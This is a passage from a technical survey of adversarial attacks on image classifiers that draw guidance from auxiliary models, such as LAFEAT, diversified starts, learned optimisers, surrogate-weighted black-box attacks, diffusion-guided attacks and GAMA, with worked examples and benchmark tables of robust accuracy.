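1. Start at a random point $x'$ within the perturbation budget.
2. Run the target on $x'$, which also provides the hidden features for $g$.
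3. If the target mislabels $x'$, stop and return it.
4. If the hidden classifier mislabels $x'$, set $w = 0$ for this step.
5. Compute the sign of the gradient of the combined objective.
6. Move a helper point $\mu$ along that sign by $2\varepsilon(1 - i/I)$ at step $i$, and clip it to the budget.
7. Move $x'$ three quarters of the way to $\mu$, add a quarter of its previous move, clip it, and return to step 2.

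With a budget of 8/255, the first move of $\mu$ is 16/255, enough to take any pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Early steps can therefore jump between distant regions. The moves shrink almost to zero over 100 steps, so the late ones refine the result.

The attacker repeats the run with several values of $w$, starting at 0.5. If none of these runs succeeds on a picture, the attacker tries each wrong class as a target, replacing the objective with the negative cross-entropy for that class. The attacker stops searching on a picture after the first success.

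### An example with a switched-off unit

A made-up network with two classes shows how a hidden layer can help where the output gives the wrong direction. The perturbation $d$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. A hidden layer computes two features, $r = 2 + d$ and $q = 1 - d$, and the hidden classifier uses $r$ as its score for the true class and $q$ as its score for the wrong class. The target's last block gives the true class a score of $1.9 + 0.1q$ and the wrong class a score of $6\max(0,\, q - 1.4)$.

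| $d$ | Output, true | Output, wrong | Hidden, true | Hidden, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.10 | 3.60 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 2.05 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

At $d = 0$, the unit that feeds the wrong class is switched off, so its gradient is zero. The only remaining gradient comes from the true class's score, which falls slightly as $d$ rises. The slope of the cross-entropy is only 0.012, but PGD uses just the sign, so it increases $d$ and ends at $d = 1$ with the correct label. The margin loss moves PGD in the same direction, and a targeted loss can't help because there is only one wrong class. PGD succeeds only when it starts below $d = -0.4$, which covers 30% of the interval.

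The leads at $d = 0$ are 2 for the output and 1 for the hidden classifier. With $w = 0.5$, the combined lead has a slope of

$$0.5 \times \frac{-0.1}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{2}{1} = 0.975 ,$$

so moving left lowers it. The slope of the objective is −0.26, and the search turns left. With plain steps of 0.1, it reaches −0.5, where the hidden classifier no longer favours the true class and drops out. By then the unit in the last block is on, and the output's own gradient leads the rest of the way. The target mislabels the input at $d = -0.8$.

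### Results against PGD and AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues attacked 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. The table shows eight of the CIFAR-10 networks. PGD ran for 100 steps of size 2/255. The two LAFEAT columns give the maximum number of forward passes the attack could use per image.

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, 6,000 | LAFEAT, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 52.94% |
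| Fast adversarial training | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.29% | 43.27% |
| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% | 39.77% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 35.14% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93% | 34.22% | 33.39% | 33.33% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 0.21% |

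LAFEAT reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 24 networks. On Feature Scattering, it also reduced accuracy well below the 40.9% left by the surrogate-guided attack. But most of its margins over AutoAttack were very small. On twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks, the less compute-intensive version fooled the network on only 6 to 16 more images out of 10,000. Its largest gain was 2.26 percentage points, on the stylized defence. Yu and colleagues took the AutoAttack figures from its public results page in November 2020 and did not rerun the attack.

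Raising the limit from 6,000 to 100,000 passes never lowered accuracy by more than 0.10 points, so the attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples it could. A different kind of search might still find more.

The smaller version uses 100 steps, six weights, and ten objectives (one untargeted and nine targeted), which gives the 6,000 forward passes. Yu and colleagues compare this with 8,300 for AutoAttack. Counting only forward passes favors LAFEAT, because each of its forward passes also needs a backward pass, while 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes belong to Square Attack, which needs none. Counting both directions, an image that withstands the attack takes up to 12,000 passes with LAFEAT and at most 11,600 with AutoAttack. The hidden classifier adds less than 0.01% to the computation.

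LAFEAT is much faster on images where the attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues compared an untargeted version with Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, run with ten restarts of 100 steps each. LAFEAT surpassed the final result of those 1,000 steps after 15 steps on TRADES, 25 on a network trained with extra unlabelled data, 4 on neural level sets and 160 on the network with the prototype conformity loss. The two attacks also differ in their loss and step sizes, so the speedup can't be attributed to the hidden layers alone.

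### How much the hidden layer contributes

In an ablation, Yu and colleagues switched four parts of LAFEAT on and off: the hidden layer, the scaled loss, the shrinking steps and the targeted runs. They counted how many of 14 defences each of the 16 combinations beat AutoAttack on.

| Other ingredients | Without hidden layer | With hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Scaled loss | 0 | 4 |
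| Shrinking steps | 1 | 5 |
| Targets | 2 | 7 |
| Scaled loss and shrinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| Scaled loss and targets | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking steps and targets | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Using the hidden layer improves the attack in every row. Yu and colleagues also report that adding it always lowered average accuracy more than adding any other missing ingredient. Yet the attack beats AutoAttack on nine defences without it. Removing either the scaled loss or the shrinking steps from the full attack weakens it more by this measure, since it then beats AutoAttack on only seven. The count is crude, because a difference of a few pictures can decide whether an attack beats AutoAttack.

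Using the hidden layer also involved a search over weights, which meant extra runs for each image. Part of the hidden layer's apparent benefit may therefore come from restarts. Giving the attack without a hidden layer the same number of runs would test this.

Yu and colleagues trained a network themselves with ordinary adversarial training, which allows a cleaner comparison. PGD left 47.06% accuracy, LAFEAT without hidden features 41.21%, and LAFEAT with them 41.05%. The hidden features therefore account for 0.16 of the 6.01 points between PGD and the full attack, or less than 3%. Similarly, the earlier attack by Kumari and colleagues gained almost nothing on such networks.

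On neural level sets, the scaled loss probably accounts for most of LAFEAT's gain. Croce and Hein used this network in their rescaling experiment, and Yu and Xu measured logit leads in the thousands on it, far above the level at which the gradient rounds to zero. A new hidden classifier could also avoid this problem just by having smaller logits. Attacking through a retrained final layer would test whether the hidden features themselves matter.

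Yu and Xu think that smaller rounding errors also weaken PGD on networks such as TRADES, where the leads are only about 2 to 10. They found that the attack's strength depends on the scale of the logits and peaks near a lead of 1. But PGD gave nearly the same accuracy in half, single and double precision, which is hard to explain if rounding is to blame. The effect may instead come from how the cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, which also changes with rescaling. Large logits put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class, while smaller ones spread it over more classes. This would fit Yu and Xu's finding that attacks improve when more classes enter the loss.

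### When the hidden classifier errs and the target doesn't

An attack that fools a hidden classifier may leave the model's final prediction unchanged. The hidden classifier receives only channel averages, whereas the layers above it can also use each feature's position in the image.

Yu and colleagues answer that errors in early features tend to spread because later layers build on them. When they attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an undefended network, the differences between clean and adversarial features grew in the layers above until the output was wrong. Undefended networks are easy to fool with almost any attack, so the experiment on the seven defences is better evidence. The algorithm also keeps the target's output in the objective, drops the hidden classifier once that classifier is wrong, and counts a success only if the full target is wrong.

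These precautions prevent false successes but do not guarantee progress. Suppose the unit in the example switched on only below $d = -0.6$. The hidden classifier would still drop out at −0.5, and the output would then push the search right until the hidden classifier returned and pushed it left. A search with small steps would oscillate around −0.5, even though an adversarial example exists at −1. LAFEAT's large early steps would jump over the gap between −0.5 and −0.6.

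The best weight also differs between defences. Yu and colleagues found a different one for each of the three they tested, which is why the attack searches over weights. If the hidden classifier already mislabels the original picture, it gives no guidance at the start. An early layer that is easy to disturb may therefore still guide the attack poorly if its classifier is often wrong on clean pictures.

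Kumari and colleagues proposed making the hidden layers more robust during training. Two additional epochs of training against perturbations of the hidden layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD from 47.12% to 53.84%. They did not test the resulting model with an attack as strong as LAFEAT. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained the hidden classifiers along with the output, which raised accuracy under their full attack only from 41.05% to 41.26%.

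### LAFIT, MORA and later use

Yu, Gao and Xu (2024), in *LAFIT*, continued the work on hidden features in a journal article on evaluating defences efficiently and reliably.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) take a different approach in *MORA*, their attack on ensemble defences, and write that LAFEAT cannot be applied to these defences. An ensemble defence averages the outputs of several networks, which are trained so that an adversarial example for one does not transfer to the others. The networks' gradients often point in different directions and partly cancel, and averaging the networks' probabilities can make the gradient vanish when the networks are confident.

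MORA reweights the ensemble's members at every step according to how easy each one is to attack. It needs no auxiliary model, because the members already belong to the target. It can also succeed without fooling most of them. If the true class has leads of 1, 1 and −3 in three members, two of them are right, but the average lead is −1/3, so the ensemble is wrong. Most of the ensemble defences that Yu and colleagues tested kept almost no accuracy under MORA, even with perturbation budgets of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, which are smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

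There is little sign that other testers have adopted these attacks. Two papers from 2025, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* and *RCR-AF*, which proposes a new activation function, cite all three, but a citation does not show that anyone ran them. The defence examined in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* was a natural target because it builds its answer from a network's intermediate representations, but the testers used standard adaptive techniques.

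## Auxiliary models that choose starting points and update steps

The match-and-deceive loss and LAFEAT both change the attack objective. An auxiliary model can instead be used to choose the starting point or update steps, leaving the objective unchanged. Two groups published such attacks in 2020 and 2021. One attack picks random directions in logit space, and the other trains a small network to replace PGD's update rule.

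### Random directions among the logits

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) point out in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that starting points with very different pixels can produce almost the same logits, so random restarts may not lead the search to different places.

Uniform noise within the budget raises some pixel values and lowers others at random, so most of the effects on any one logit cancel out. If a logit depends linearly on $n$ pixel values, with gradient entries of equal magnitude, a full step along the sign of the gradient changes the logit $\sqrt{3n}$ times as much as random noise typically does. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is 96 times as much.

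Tashiro and colleagues therefore choose the direction in the space of logits and let the gradient find the pixels. They draw a weight $w_i$ for each class, uniformly between −1 and 1, and compute

$$v(x, f, w) = \frac{\nabla_x \sum_i w_i f_i(x)}{\left\| \nabla_x \sum_i w_i f_i(x) \right\|_2} ,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. Moving the picture along $v$ raises the logits with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. They call this output diversified sampling. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so the direction is not an attack by itself.

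### Starting points from the target's own gradient

With full access to the target, the attacker uses the formula only to choose where PGD starts. The attacker draws weights, takes two steps of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of $v$ from a random point within the budget, clips the result and runs PGD from there. Each restart uses new weights. This version needs no auxiliary model because $v$ comes from the target itself.

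On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform noise. Two ordinary PGD steps raised the uniform-noise distance only to 0.43, because PGD pushes every starting point in much the same direction.

In the one-dimensional trap with three classes, the weighted sum has a slope of $1.5w_2 - 3.2w_3$, which is negative half the time, so half of the diversified starts land on the adversarial example at $d = -1$. A uniform start succeeds about 47% of the time with the cross-entropy. The method gains very little here because, with only one pixel, there are no changes to different pixels that could cancel each other out. But if success depends on twenty particular pixels at once, a uniform start almost never sets them all correctly, while a direction that raises the right logit may move all twenty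 together.

Tashiro and colleagues compared starting points on adversarially trained networks, using the margin objective, 20 restarts and the same total number of steps. In the last column of the table, each start targets one wrong class instead of a random mixture of classes.

| Network | Uniform starts | Diversified starts | Starts aimed at one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's, MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 89.95% |
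| Mądry's, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 44.33% |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 42.2% |

Diversified starts help on all three datasets, though only barely on MNIST. Targeting one class at a time works slightly better. So for PGD in the maximum norm, diversified starts probably help because they favour different wrong classes, and random weights are only one way to achieve this.

With more steps and a shrinking step size, the diversified attack reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.00%, just below the 44.04% Croce and Hein report for AutoAttack. The attack used 20 restarts of 150 steps, one-sixtieth of the steps Gowal and colleagues had used for their tuned attacks.

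Diversified starts help more where PGD stalls. Fu and colleagues used them to break their label-smoothed network. Tashiro and colleagues also tested six published defences, including Feature Scattering. On five of them, diversified starts lowered accuracy by 0.84 to 4.50 points more than uniform starts did. On the sixth, accuracy fell from 56.49% to 39.52%. The sixth is probably Feature Scattering, because other strong attacks reduced that defence's accuracy to between 36% and 43%. If so, the attack with diversified starts, which used 400 gradient computations on the target alone, did slightly better than the surrogate-guided attack, which left accuracy at 40.9% after 50 steps through two networks.

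However, the advantage of diversified starts appears only over several restarts. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first diversified start was sometimes worse than a uniform start, since a random mixture of logits can also lead to a poor local optimum.

### Directions from a surrogate when the target hides its gradient

An attacker who can only query the target and see its outputs cannot compute $v(x, f, w)$. Tashiro and colleagues therefore replace $f$ with a surrogate model $h$ and use $v(x, h, w)$ to propose changes to the image. The surrogate sets the direction of each step, but the objective still comes from the target's scores.

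They built this into several existing attacks. The simplest is SimBA, which normally tries directions from a fixed list. The modified version repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random and draw new weights $w$.
2. Compute $v(x', h, w)$ at the current picture $x'$.
3. Ask the target to score the picture after a short move along $v$ and, if that does not raise the objective, after the same move in the opposite direction.
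4. Keep the first move that raises the objective, or stay put if neither does.

The surrogate only has to provide directions that noticeably change the target's logits, because the attack uses the target's output to choose whether to step forward or backward along each one. With a VGG19 surrogate and a ResNet50 target, the proposed changes spread the target's logits about ten times as widely as random noise of the same length.

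The next table gives the average number of queries each attack made to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, measured on 300 images. RGF estimates the gradient by querying the target at random nearby points, and P-RGF improves the estimate with a surrogate model's gradient. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 97% of the images.

| Attack | Surrogates | Queries, untargeted | Queries, targeted |
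|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 0 | 909 | 7,114 |
| SimBA, diversified | 4 | 242 | 3,503 |
| RGF | 0 | 633 | 3,141 |
| P-RGF | 1 | 211 | 2,296 |
| RGF, diversified | 1 | 133 | 1,043 |

These figures are for changes measured by Euclidean length. In the maximum norm, the advantage over the best attack without a surrogate largely disappears. Untargeted attacks took an average of 60 queries with Square Attack and 78 with diversified RGF using four surrogates. For targeted attacks, diversified RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack (1,242 against 2,317), but its success rate was 97.7% instead of 100%.

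The saving is largest when the target returns only a label. Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. After 10,000 queries, its median perturbation length was 4.30 with random directions and 0.57 with diversified ones. HopSkipJump, the best of the attacks without a surrogate, reached 1.79. Directions aimed at one wrong class at a time reached only 2.01, so the random mixtures matter here, unlike with PGD. Moving along a boundary takes many different directions, and aiming at single classes provides only one per wrong class.

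### When the surrogate is a poor match

A surrogate with random, untrained weights did not diversify the target's outputs at all, but five surrogates that Tashiro and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes still helped, even though none of those classes were under attack. With these surrogates, Boundary Attack reached a median perturbation length of 0.98, compared with 0.57 when the surrogates were trained on the full dataset. SimBA's untargeted attack took 491 queries, roughly halfway between the best result and the one without surrogates.

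For targeted attacks with SimBA, those five surrogates barely reduced the average number of queries, from 7,114 to 6,925, and the success rate fell from 97.0% to 94.7%. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the search got stuck because the surrogates confine it to part of the input space. The formula supports this, because at any given picture $v$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the surrogate's logits. A surrogate with 100 classes can therefore propose directions in at most 100 dimensions, and five such surrogates cover at most 500 of the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. If none of those directions raises the objective, SimBA stays where it is, even if there is a better point nearby. Tashiro and colleagues suggest trying random directions for a while when that happens.

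The worst mismatch was in the training method. In the next experiment, SimBA attacked an adversarially trained ResNeXt101 using different surrogates.

| Surrogate | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 2,824 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 80.0% | 4,337 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet152 | 98.0% | 1,066 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 |

The attack performed worse with an ordinary surrogate than with none, which is consistent with what Springer and colleagues found for transfer attacks. Adding a good surrogate to a bad one reversed almost all of this loss, which helps an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained.

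In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) show that published tests usually overstate how well attacks transfer from a surrogate to the target model, because the attacks use information that a real outsider would lack, such as the target's training data and number of classes.

### Weighting a surrogate by how well it fits

An attack can limit the damage from a bad surrogate by measuring how useful the surrogate is. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different Ma from the one who wrote *Imbalanced Gradients*) does this for targets that return only a label. Its attack, Prior-OPT, searches for the direction $\theta$ that minimizes $g(\theta)$, the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in that direction. To improve $\theta$,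 it needs the gradient of $g$, which it has to estimate from queries.

Let $p$ be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, and $u_1, \dots, u_{q-1}$ random directions at right angles to $p$ and to each other. The best estimate that uses only these $q$ directions is

$$(\nabla g \cdot p)\,p + \sum_{i=1}^{q-1} (\nabla g \cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

Each direction gets a weight equal to the slope of $g$ along it. A surrogate that points the wrong way has a slope near zero, so it contributes almost nothing. Computing a single value of $g$ takes a binary search with many queries, so another version replaces each slope with its sign, which takes one query. But a sign is always 1 or −1, so the surrogate then gets no more weight than any random direction.

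Their formula gives the expected accuracy of the reduced estimate, measured as the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. For an image of 150,528 values, the table shows how much accuracy is lost by using 200 directions instead of the full estimate.

| Cosine between surrogate's and true gradient | Signs only | Full slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.302 |

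A useless surrogate does almost no harm in either column, because 199 of the 200 directions are random. A good surrogate helps very little if the attack uses only signs. Prior-OPT approximates the full slopes, using slightly more queries than the version that uses only signs. Its developers say that earlier attacks combining surrogates with label-only queries set the surrogate's weight by trial and error. They report that Prior-OPT is more query-efficient than 11 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

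Other attacks use the target's outputs to adjust the surrogates in different ways. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), BASES changes the weights within an ensemble of surrogates after it receives outputs from the target, while TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates and then searches over the generator's inputs.

### An update rule learned from data

PGD bases each step on the current gradient alone. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, replace this rule with a trained network $m$ that has a memory:

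$$(u_t,\, s_{t+1}) = m\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}), y),\; s_t\bigr), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, u_t\bigr).$$

The network takes the gradient of the attack objective and its memory $s_t$ from the previous step, and outputs an update direction $u_t$ and a new memory. It is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with two layers of 20 units. The same LSTM processes each pixel value separately and keeps a separate memory for each, so it needs only about 5,000 parameters. Every entry of $u_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so a pixel can move by less than the full step $\alpha$.

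This auxiliary model changes only the update step, not the objective or the starting point. Its design suggests that it could help when PGD cycles and the gradient at some pixel flips sign at every step, because the LSTM's memory can register the pattern and shorten the step. But the LSTM's only input is the target model's gradient, one pixel at a time. In the one-dimensional trap, the gradient steadily points away from the adversarial example, so the LSTM would have to learn to move against the gradient with nothing in its input to indicate that the gradient's direction is wrong.

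To train the optimiser, Yang and colleagues run it for 20 steps on many pictures and adjust its parameters to raise

$$J = \sum_{t} \Bigl( L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}), y) - \lambda\, \|u_t - \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \Bigr).$$

The first term rewards a high attack objective at every step. The second, with $\lambda = 0.1$, penalises departures from PGD's direction, which made training faster and the resulting attack stronger. If the code sums this penalty over pixels, as the formula does, a direction that differs from PGD's by 0.1 at each of 3,072 pixel values adds a penalty of about 3 per step, as much as the true class's whole lead on some adversarially trained networks. So the learned rule is likely to stay close to PGD.

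An optimiser trained on one defence might learn only what works against that defence. The full method therefore trains on four defended networks and simulates transfer to an unfamiliar one. In each round, it holds out one network and computes how a training step on the other three would change the optimiser. It then updates the optimiser to improve both the current version's attacks on those three and the changed version's attacks on the held-out network. The trained optimiser can attack new networks without further training.

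### How much the learned rule adds

Yang and colleagues first trained a separate optimiser for each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and compared each optimiser with PGD, using the margin objective and 20 steps. The learned optimisers reduced accuracy by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than PGD did, for example to 58.57% instead of 58.73%. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.01 points, so the gain is real but small, at about 15 images in 10,000.

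On defences outside the training set, even that gain vanished. The full method left 56.74% or 56.75% accuracy on one network, where PGD had left 56.77%, and 46.68% or 46.69% on another, where PGD had left 46.69%. Optimisers trained without the rehearsal did slightly worse than PGD on the same networks. A poor match therefore weakens the attack by less than 0.1 points here, much less than a mismatched surrogate did, because the learned rule still follows the target's own gradient.

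The results look better in the main comparison with AutoAttack, but that comparison uses the learned optimiser together with diversified starts. Both attacks in the table's last two columns use 20 of those starts and 100 steps.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Diversified starts | Diversified starts and learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 63.12% | 60.04% | 60.10% | 59.98% |
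| HYDRA | 59.53% | 57.20% | 57.24% | 57.12% |
| Pre-training | 57.07% | 54.94% | 54.96% | 54.81% |
| TRADES | 55.22% | 53.09% | 53.09% | 53.02% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.93% | 43.41% | 43.50% | 43.32% |

The combined attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 12 networks in the full comparison, usually by 0.03 to 0.15 points. On the five networks in the table, the learned rule accounts for 3% to 7% of the improvement over PGD. An attack with diversified starts and PGD's ordinary update achieves the rest. LAFEAT did marginally better on TRADES and fast adversarial training.

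Oddly, the learned rule's small gain carried over to unseen networks in this longer test. On the eight of 12 networks that were not in the training set, it beat diversified starts alone by 0.05 to 0.18 points. Step size may explain this, because the comparison attack took 100 steps of a fixed 2/255, which are too coarse to settle on a narrow target, while the learned rule can take smaller ones. A simple schedule of shrinking steps, like the one Tashiro and colleagues used in their tuned attack, might achieve the same gain without training. However, when Yang and colleagues added their optimiser to Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, it still gained 0.10 to 0.33 points after 100 steps, so step size may not fully explain the gain. Those optimisers, though, were trained on the defence they attacked.

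The combined attack also matched AutoAttack or beat it by up to 0.05 points on three CIFAR-100 networks and two ImageNet networks, with an optimiser trained only on CIFAR-10. No run on those datasets used diversified starts alone, so the starts may account for all of this performance. The attack takes 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with the 7,400 that Yang and colleagues count for AutoAttack.

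All of these networks were adversarially trained, and ordinary attacks already came close to the best known result on most of them. It is still an open question whether a learned update rule helps against a defence such as Feature Scattering, where PGD stalls far from the best point.

### Maxima that belong to the surrogate

A pure transfer attack does not use the target during the search, so it can end at a point that fools only the surrogate.

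In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then tested the altered pictures on eight other networks. A standard momentum attack, which averages the gradient over past steps, fooled the ResNet50 on 99.8% of pictures but the other networks on only 28.6% on average. When the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, it succeeded on 98.1% of pictures on the ResNet50 and on at most 0.2% on any other network.

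The search found excellent points for the ResNet50, but they were specific to that network. Niu and colleagues attribute this to narrow maxima. Near a maximum, the objective falls by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} c r^2$ at distance $r$, where $c$ is the curvature. If another network has a similar maximum slightly to one side, a point on a narrow peak (large $c$) loses most of its effect on that network, while a point on a broad peak keeps most of it.

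Their remedy samples the neighbourhood before each step. The attack computes the gradient at 20 points around the current picture and moves along the average, so a peak much narrower than the neighbourhood has little influence. Random sampling already does this, but its gradients are unsteady. Niu and colleagues place each new sample in the direction of the gradient from the previous sample, at a random distance for each pixel:

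$$x'_i = x' + |r_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}),$$

where $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample and $r_i$ is uniform noise of up to twice the budget.

| Sampling around the current picture | Success on the ResNet50 | Average success on eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Guided by all previous gradients | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Guided by the last gradient | 99.3% | 79.9% |

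These methods succeed at nearly the same rate on the surrogate, but their transfer success differs by up to 21 points, so testers can learn almost nothing about how well an attack transfers from its success on its own surrogate. Plots of the objective around the finished examples show broader maxima for the last method, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove that breadth is the cause. Even with this method, the other networks assigned the chosen class to only 3% to 29% of the targeted examples.

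### Generative models as guides

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead uses a generative auxiliary model. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and an attacker can use those steps to steer the image towards one that the target model misclassifies. The diffusion model provides information about what natural images look like, and it need not resemble the target model.

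*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) bears most directly on the problem of narrow maxima. Its attack combines a diffusion model with a surrogate classifier and optimises the image directly against the surrogate. The images overfitted to the surrogate, as in ordinary transfer attacks, so a generative model does not solve the problem by itself. To reduce this overfitting, the attack includes images from the intermediate diffusion steps when computing the gradient, which resembles averaging over a neighbourhood.

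*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) queries the target model directly instead of using a surrogate. The attack converts the original picture into the diffusion model's noisy internal form, then removes the noise step by step. After each step, it tries small changes to the internal form, runs the decoded pictures through the target, and uses the resulting scores to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class. The attack reduced average accuracy across eleven target networks to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack. Part of this 5.6-point difference comes from the information gained through its 720 queries per picture, since a transfer attack uses none.

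One variant steers the diffusion model itself towards the class that the target model currently ranks second. This lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points with one extra query per step, but it may add visible features of the wrong class. Choosing a promising wrong class also helped targeted attacks on Feature Scattering.

These accuracies are not comparable with the robust accuracy figures for PGD or AutoAttack, because Chen and colleagues set no limit on how much a pixel may change in the finished picture. The same caution applies to the success rates near 100% that the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports for a diffusion-based attack on leading RobustBench networks, since a defence trained against changes of 8/255 may not withstand larger ones. The survey also describes a method closer to PGD, which uses a diffusion model after every step to pull the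 picture back towards natural images. This restricts the search without favouring the points that PGD misses within its budget.

AdvFlow is an exception because it keeps the pixel budget. It searches among the inputs of a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random numbers into a picture in one pass, and clips the result. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) lists AdvFlow with CGAttack and DifAttack, which learn from a surrogate what adversarial changes look like and then adapt to the target through queries. The paper criticizes many such methods for depending on transfer from a surrogate or on additional training. All three methods are for attackers who cannot see the target's gradient.

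## GAMA: guidance from the target's own output on the clean image

An auxiliary model has to be trained, and a badly matched one can weaken the attack. Sriramanan and colleagues avoid both problems with the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), which takes its guidance from the target's own output probabilities on the clean image. The match-and-deceive loss pulls the target towards a surrogate, whereas GAMA only pushes the target away from its clean output, so GAMA's results help to show whether guidance needs a second network.

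### The objective

Write $p_i(x)$ for the probability that the target gives class $i$ on the clean picture and $p_i(x')$ for the same probability on the perturbed one. GAMA maximises

$$L = \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first two terms are the margin, computed on probabilities instead of logits. The third is the squared distance between the target's two outputs. Its weight $\lambda$ falls to zero during the run, so the attack ends on the plain margin. On CIFAR-10 a run has 100 steps:

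1. Run the target on the clean picture and store its probabilities.
2. Add either $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel value at random.
3. Move every pixel by $2\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient of $L$ and clip the result to the budget.
4. Lower $\lambda$ by 2 after each step. It starts at 50 and reaches zero after 25 steps.
5. Continue on the margin alone, and divide the step size by 10 at step 60 and again at step 85.

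Apart from the one extra forward pass for the clean picture, this takes as much computation as 100 steps of PGD.

### Which classes the added term favours

The stored probabilities $p_i(x)$ don't depend on the perturbation, so the gradient of the added term is

$$2\lambda \sum_i \bigl(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\bigr)\, \nabla_x p_i(x') .$$

Each class gets a weight proportional to how far its probability has already moved, so the attack pushes that probability further in the same direction. The margin alone ignores every wrong class except the strongest. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the weighting to momentum because the weights reflect the combined effect of all earlier steps.

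Suppose class 1 is the true class, and the target gives three classes the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the clean image and (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) on the perturbed one. Class 2 is still the more probable of the two wrong classes, but class 3's probability has risen four times as much. The table gives the weight of each class's gradient in the whole objective.

| $\lambda$ | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
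|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | −3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At this point class 3 has the larger weight as long as $\lambda$ is above 8.3, which is true for the first 21 steps. If class 3 overtakes class 2 in that time, the margin will keep pushing it up after the added term is gone. In this sense, GAMA could replace a series of targeted attacks, because the early steps show which wrong class responds most to the pixels and the added term then favours it.

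At the clean image, the differences are all zero and so is the gradient of the added term, which is one reason to start from noise. Noise that takes only the values $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ starts the attack about 1.7 times as far from the clean image, in Euclidean distance, as uniform noise typically does. Sriramanan and colleagues expect the extra distance to make the first gradients more reliable.

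In the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues, the formula measures the distance from the clean image, but the printed algorithm measures it from the noisy start, so the added term is again zero at the first step. A conference reviewer raised a similar problem for a search that starts at the clean image. The first step then follows the margin alone, which lowers the output for the true class and raises it for one rival, and from the second step on the added term mostly repeats the margin's effect. The same reviewer thought that the submitted code minimised the distance instead of maximising it, but recommended acceptance after reading the response.

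### When the added term points the wrong way

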